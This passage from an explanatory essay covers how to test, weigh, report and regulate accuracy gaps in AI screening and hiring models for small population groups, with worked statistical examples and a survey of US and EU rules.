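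The excuse is weak when developers collect less data on a group because it costs more. Suppose city hospital records cost $2 each and rural ones $20, and a developer has bought 10,000 city records and 100 rural ones. Each group has its own model, and the error due to scarce data is 2 × n^(−0.5), as in one of the earlier learning curves. Scarce data then adds 2 percentage points to the error for city patients and 20 for rural patients. Moving $6,000 of the budget would buy 300 more rural records and 3,000 fewer city ones. The added error would fall to 10 points for rural patients and rise to 2.4 for city patients. Even if only 5% of patients were rural, the two models together would make slightly fewer errors. The developer intended no harm, but could have foreseen the gap and reduced it without spending more.

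Neither argument fits a group with good reason to withhold its data. Migrants may avoid a clinic's research programme for fear that their records will reach the immigration police. The developers did not choose this shortage and can't fix it by trying harder to collect data. Nor are the migrants to blame for protecting themselves. Whoever made sharing data dangerous is mainly responsible, perhaps a government that uses medical records for deportations. A developer can offer enforceable limits on how anyone uses the data, or let an organisation the migrants trust run the test and release only the error counts. Some migrants may still refuse, and those who agree may differ from those who don't.

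In all three cases, using the model is a separate decision from collecting the data. A hospital that did not contribute to a data shortage is still responsible for some of the consequences if it knows about the gap and uses the model anyway.

### Causes and responsibility

No statistical test can determine who is responsible for the gap. In the rural example, it would have been smaller if the developer had spent its budget differently, if the government had paid to digitise rural records, or if regulators had demanded rural test results, so all three helped cause it. Who is at fault depends on what each party knew, what it could have done and what it owed to rural patients.

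Suk makes a related point in the commentary discussed earlier, a response to a 2026 article by the psychometrician Ying Cheng. Cheng compared fairness research in testing and machine learning, concentrating on measures of equality such as equal error rates. Suk replies that this leaves out equity, the aim of reducing unjust gaps in outcomes, which may require treating people differently. But treating people differently doesn't necessarily reduce those gaps. For example, an adaptive test gives each person questions suited to their ability, but test designers do this mainly to measure ability more precisely, and it could widen or narrow gaps between groups.

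Suk argues that we can't judge whether either aim has been met without knowing what causes gaps in outcomes, and that measures of association alone can't reveal this. A causal analysis might show that a gap comes from the choice of hospitals rather than from biology, but someone would still have to judge whether that choice was legitimate. Suk acknowledges that making smaller outcome gaps the goal is itself a value commitment.

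### False alarms and missed unfairness

People who agree on what would be unfair may still have too little evidence to know whether it is happening. They may then act on a gap that isn't real or ignore one that is. The Guidelines' four-fifths rule for adverse impact shows how small samples affect the risk of both mistakes.

Suppose an employer hires half of a very large group of applicants, and 20 people apply from a smaller group. The employer breaks the rule if it hires fewer than 8 of those 20, because four-fifths of 50% is 40%. The table shows how often the rule would fail if the smaller group's true chance of being hired were also 50%, and if it were only 35%.

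| | False alarm (true chance 50%) | Missed gap (true chance 35%) |
|---|---|---|
| Four-fifths rule, 20 applicants | 13% | 40% |
| Same rule, but the result must also be significant | 2% | 75% |
| Four-fifths rule, 200 applicants | 0.2% | 8% |

*An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* similarly concluded that the rule misses many real cases of discrimination and flags fair practices as discriminatory a substantial fraction of the time. Requiring statistical significance protects employers from false accusations, but with 20 applicants it misses three out of four serious gaps.

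The right balance depends on what each mistake costs. Let q be the probability that a serious fault exists, L the cost of leaving it in place and F the cost of acting needlessly. Acting is worthwhile if

q × L > (1 − q) × F

In the screening table, the model caught 70% of sick people in each group, and the difference had a standard error of 4.7 points. If all true differences were equally plausible beforehand, there is about a 14% chance that the model misses at least 5 more of every 100 sick people in group B than in group A. The clinic should then act if leaving such a fault would do more than about six times as much harm as acting needlessly. Someone with good evidence that such models usually work equally well for both groups would start from a lower probability, so the clinic should state its starting assumption.

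### The burden of proof

If critics have to prove that a model is unfair, they will usually fail when the group is small, and developers can protect themselves by testing fewer people. Developers would also usually fail for small groups if they had to prove that a model works equally well for everyone, because equivalence tests need so many cases. If that requirement were strict, people in small groups could lose access to models that would help them.

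It is more reasonable to put the burden on whoever can get the evidence most easily, and to demand more evidence when mistakes would do more harm. The EEOC's Guidelines partly follow this approach by requiring an employer to justify a test once there is evidence of adverse impact. If an employer has not kept the required records and employs few members of a group compared with the local labour market, federal agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing records. Large employers and test developers may have to run fairness studies, but small employers generally don't.

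By the same reasoning, the company that sells a medical model should carry more of the burden than a single hospital. A hospital might see ten patients from a group, but the company could combine results from a hundred hospitals, and it knows how it built the model. Reuel and colleagues found that outside evaluators report on performance disparities more thoroughly than developers do, but that only developers can report authoritatively on where their data came from. In interviews, developers said they give such disclosures low priority unless they help sell the product or are required by law. Companies are therefore unlikely to produce the evidence if they are expected to but face no penalty for failing.

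### Options when a group is too small to test

Collecting more test cases is the most direct way to settle the question. The screening model's developers would need about 480 more people from group B, about 210 of them sick, for the confidence interval on the difference in sensitivity to fit within 5 points. A clinic that sees 20 people from the group each month would take two years to find them. Using several clinics or older records would be quicker. When an employer's own numbers are too small to be reliable, the EEOC's Guidelines let agencies consider results from a longer period, or from other places that used the same procedure in similar circumstances.

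The clinic could use the model during those two years and monitor the results. If sensitivity stayed at 70%, the model would miss about 63 of the 210 sick people, which would be hard to defend if a better method were available. Monitoring also works only if the clinic finds out what happened to people the model didn't flag, which it could do by giving a random sample of them a full examination. The clinic should decide in advance what result would make it stop, and allow for repeated checks, since monthly testing will eventually produce a false alarm.

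Restricting the model to group A would protect group B only if doctors working alone would do better than the model. If the model catches 70% of group B's sick people, the restriction would help 10 more in every 100 when doctors alone would catch 80%, but harm 10 in every 100 when they would catch 60%. A restriction can also become permanent, because a clinic that never uses the model for group B gains no evidence about how well it works for that group.

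Adding human review is often a good compromise. In the screening test, the model didn't flag 166 people in group B, of whom 33 were sick. If doctors examined all 166 and found half of the 33 cases, sensitivity would rise from 70% to 85%, and each extra case found would take about ten examinations. The doctors might trust the model too much or make the same mistakes it does, so the clinic should measure their errors by group as well.

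Lowering the threshold for group B would catch more sick people and cause more false alarms. Choosing the new threshold requires data from group B, which the developers have little of. With 110 sick people, a threshold that appears to catch 85% of them could really catch between about 78% and 92%. Employers also face a legal obstacle, because in 1991 Congress banned different cut-offs by race, sex or religion in job tests. Lowering the threshold for everyone avoids the legal problem, but in the screening test, each extra percentage point of false alarms in group A means 32 more healthy people are flagged.

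For the screening model, combining human review with further testing seems best. Too many of the unflagged people in group B are ill for the clinic to send them home unexamined, whatever causes the accuracy gap.

### Reporting a gap

A report should give readers the information they need to judge both the gap and the decision that followed. A short template, filled in here for the screening model, is enough.

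| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Test cases, and how many have the outcome | A: 4,000, of whom 800; B: 250, of whom 110 |
| Gap and 95% interval | Accuracy 6 points lower in B (1.4 to 10.6) |
| Smallest gap the test would reliably detect | 6.7 points for accuracy, 14 for sensitivity |
| Groups examined | Two, chosen in advance |
| Error rates | Sensitivity 70% and specificity 95% in both |
| Meaning of a flag | 78% of flagged people are ill in A, 92% in B |
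| Source of the outcomes | Doctors' diagnoses, with no second check |
| Training cases by group | Not released |
| Explanations still open | Missed diagnoses; more severe illness in B |
| Decision | Doctors examine everyone in B without a flag |
| Person responsible and review date | A named clinician; after 480 more cases from B |

The entries marked "not released" or "no second check" are as important as the numbers, because they show which explanations nobody has examined. The last row makes it harder for a temporary measure to continue unnoticed.

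### How rules treat small groups

Under the four-fifths rule, a group's selection rate may fall below four-fifths of the highest group's rate without counting as adverse impact if the difference is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant (EEOC, 1978). Smaller differences can still count if they are both statistically and practically significant. The EEOC's Guidelines define selection procedures broadly enough to include AI screening tools (National Law Review, 2026).

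The Guidelines may soon disappear. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the employment section of the Civil Rights Act. Later that month, federal officials still extended approval for the related record-keeping to June 2029, according to DirectEmployers (2026). On July 31, the government's personnel office removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring rules. The change has limited effect on private employers, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026).

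The EEOC planned to repeal the interpretive parts in November, effective January 2027, though other agencies could keep applying them, according to National Law Review. By October it had sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The repeal had apparently not become final by early December. Employers could still face claims without the Guidelines because disparate impact law exists independently of them, as Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) stresses. Courts would then have to decide how to treat small groups without that guidance. Some states have their own rules. Since January 2026, for example, Illinois has banned the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use it, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

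New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. The auditor compares selection rates or scores by sex, race and ethnicity, but may exclude from the comparison any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The published summary must then include the reason for the exclusion, the category's size and its selection or scoring rate. A percentage is a poor measure of whether a group is too small. An auditor could exclude a category of 900 people among 50,000 applicants, even though 900 is enough to detect a gap of about 4 points if the selection rate is near 20%. But a category of 12 among 500 applicants would have to stay in, although 12 people are too few to estimate a selection rate reliably.

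Weak enforcement adds to the problem. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law ineffective, citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city agency also reviewed bias audits inadequately, and it agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

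The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and medicine, to use training and test data that are "sufficiently representative" of the people the system is for, and to identify gaps in the data. It sets no minimum number of cases per group. The Act also lets these developers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when that is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data would not do. They must protect the data and delete them once they have corrected the bias. This removes one legal reason for not testing small groups, though people may still not trust developers with their data. The requirements were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028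 for products such as medical devices.

Guidance on medical AI also doesn't set fixed numbers. In 2021 regulators in the United States, Canada and Britain published joint principles for machine learning in medical devices. The principles recommend that clinical studies, training data and test data include samples of adequate size that represent the intended patients in characteristics such as age, sex, race and ethnicity. They aren't binding and don't define "adequate" for any group. A developer can work out the size needed for each group with the sample-size calculations described earlier, once it has decided how large a difference in missed diagnoses would be acceptable.
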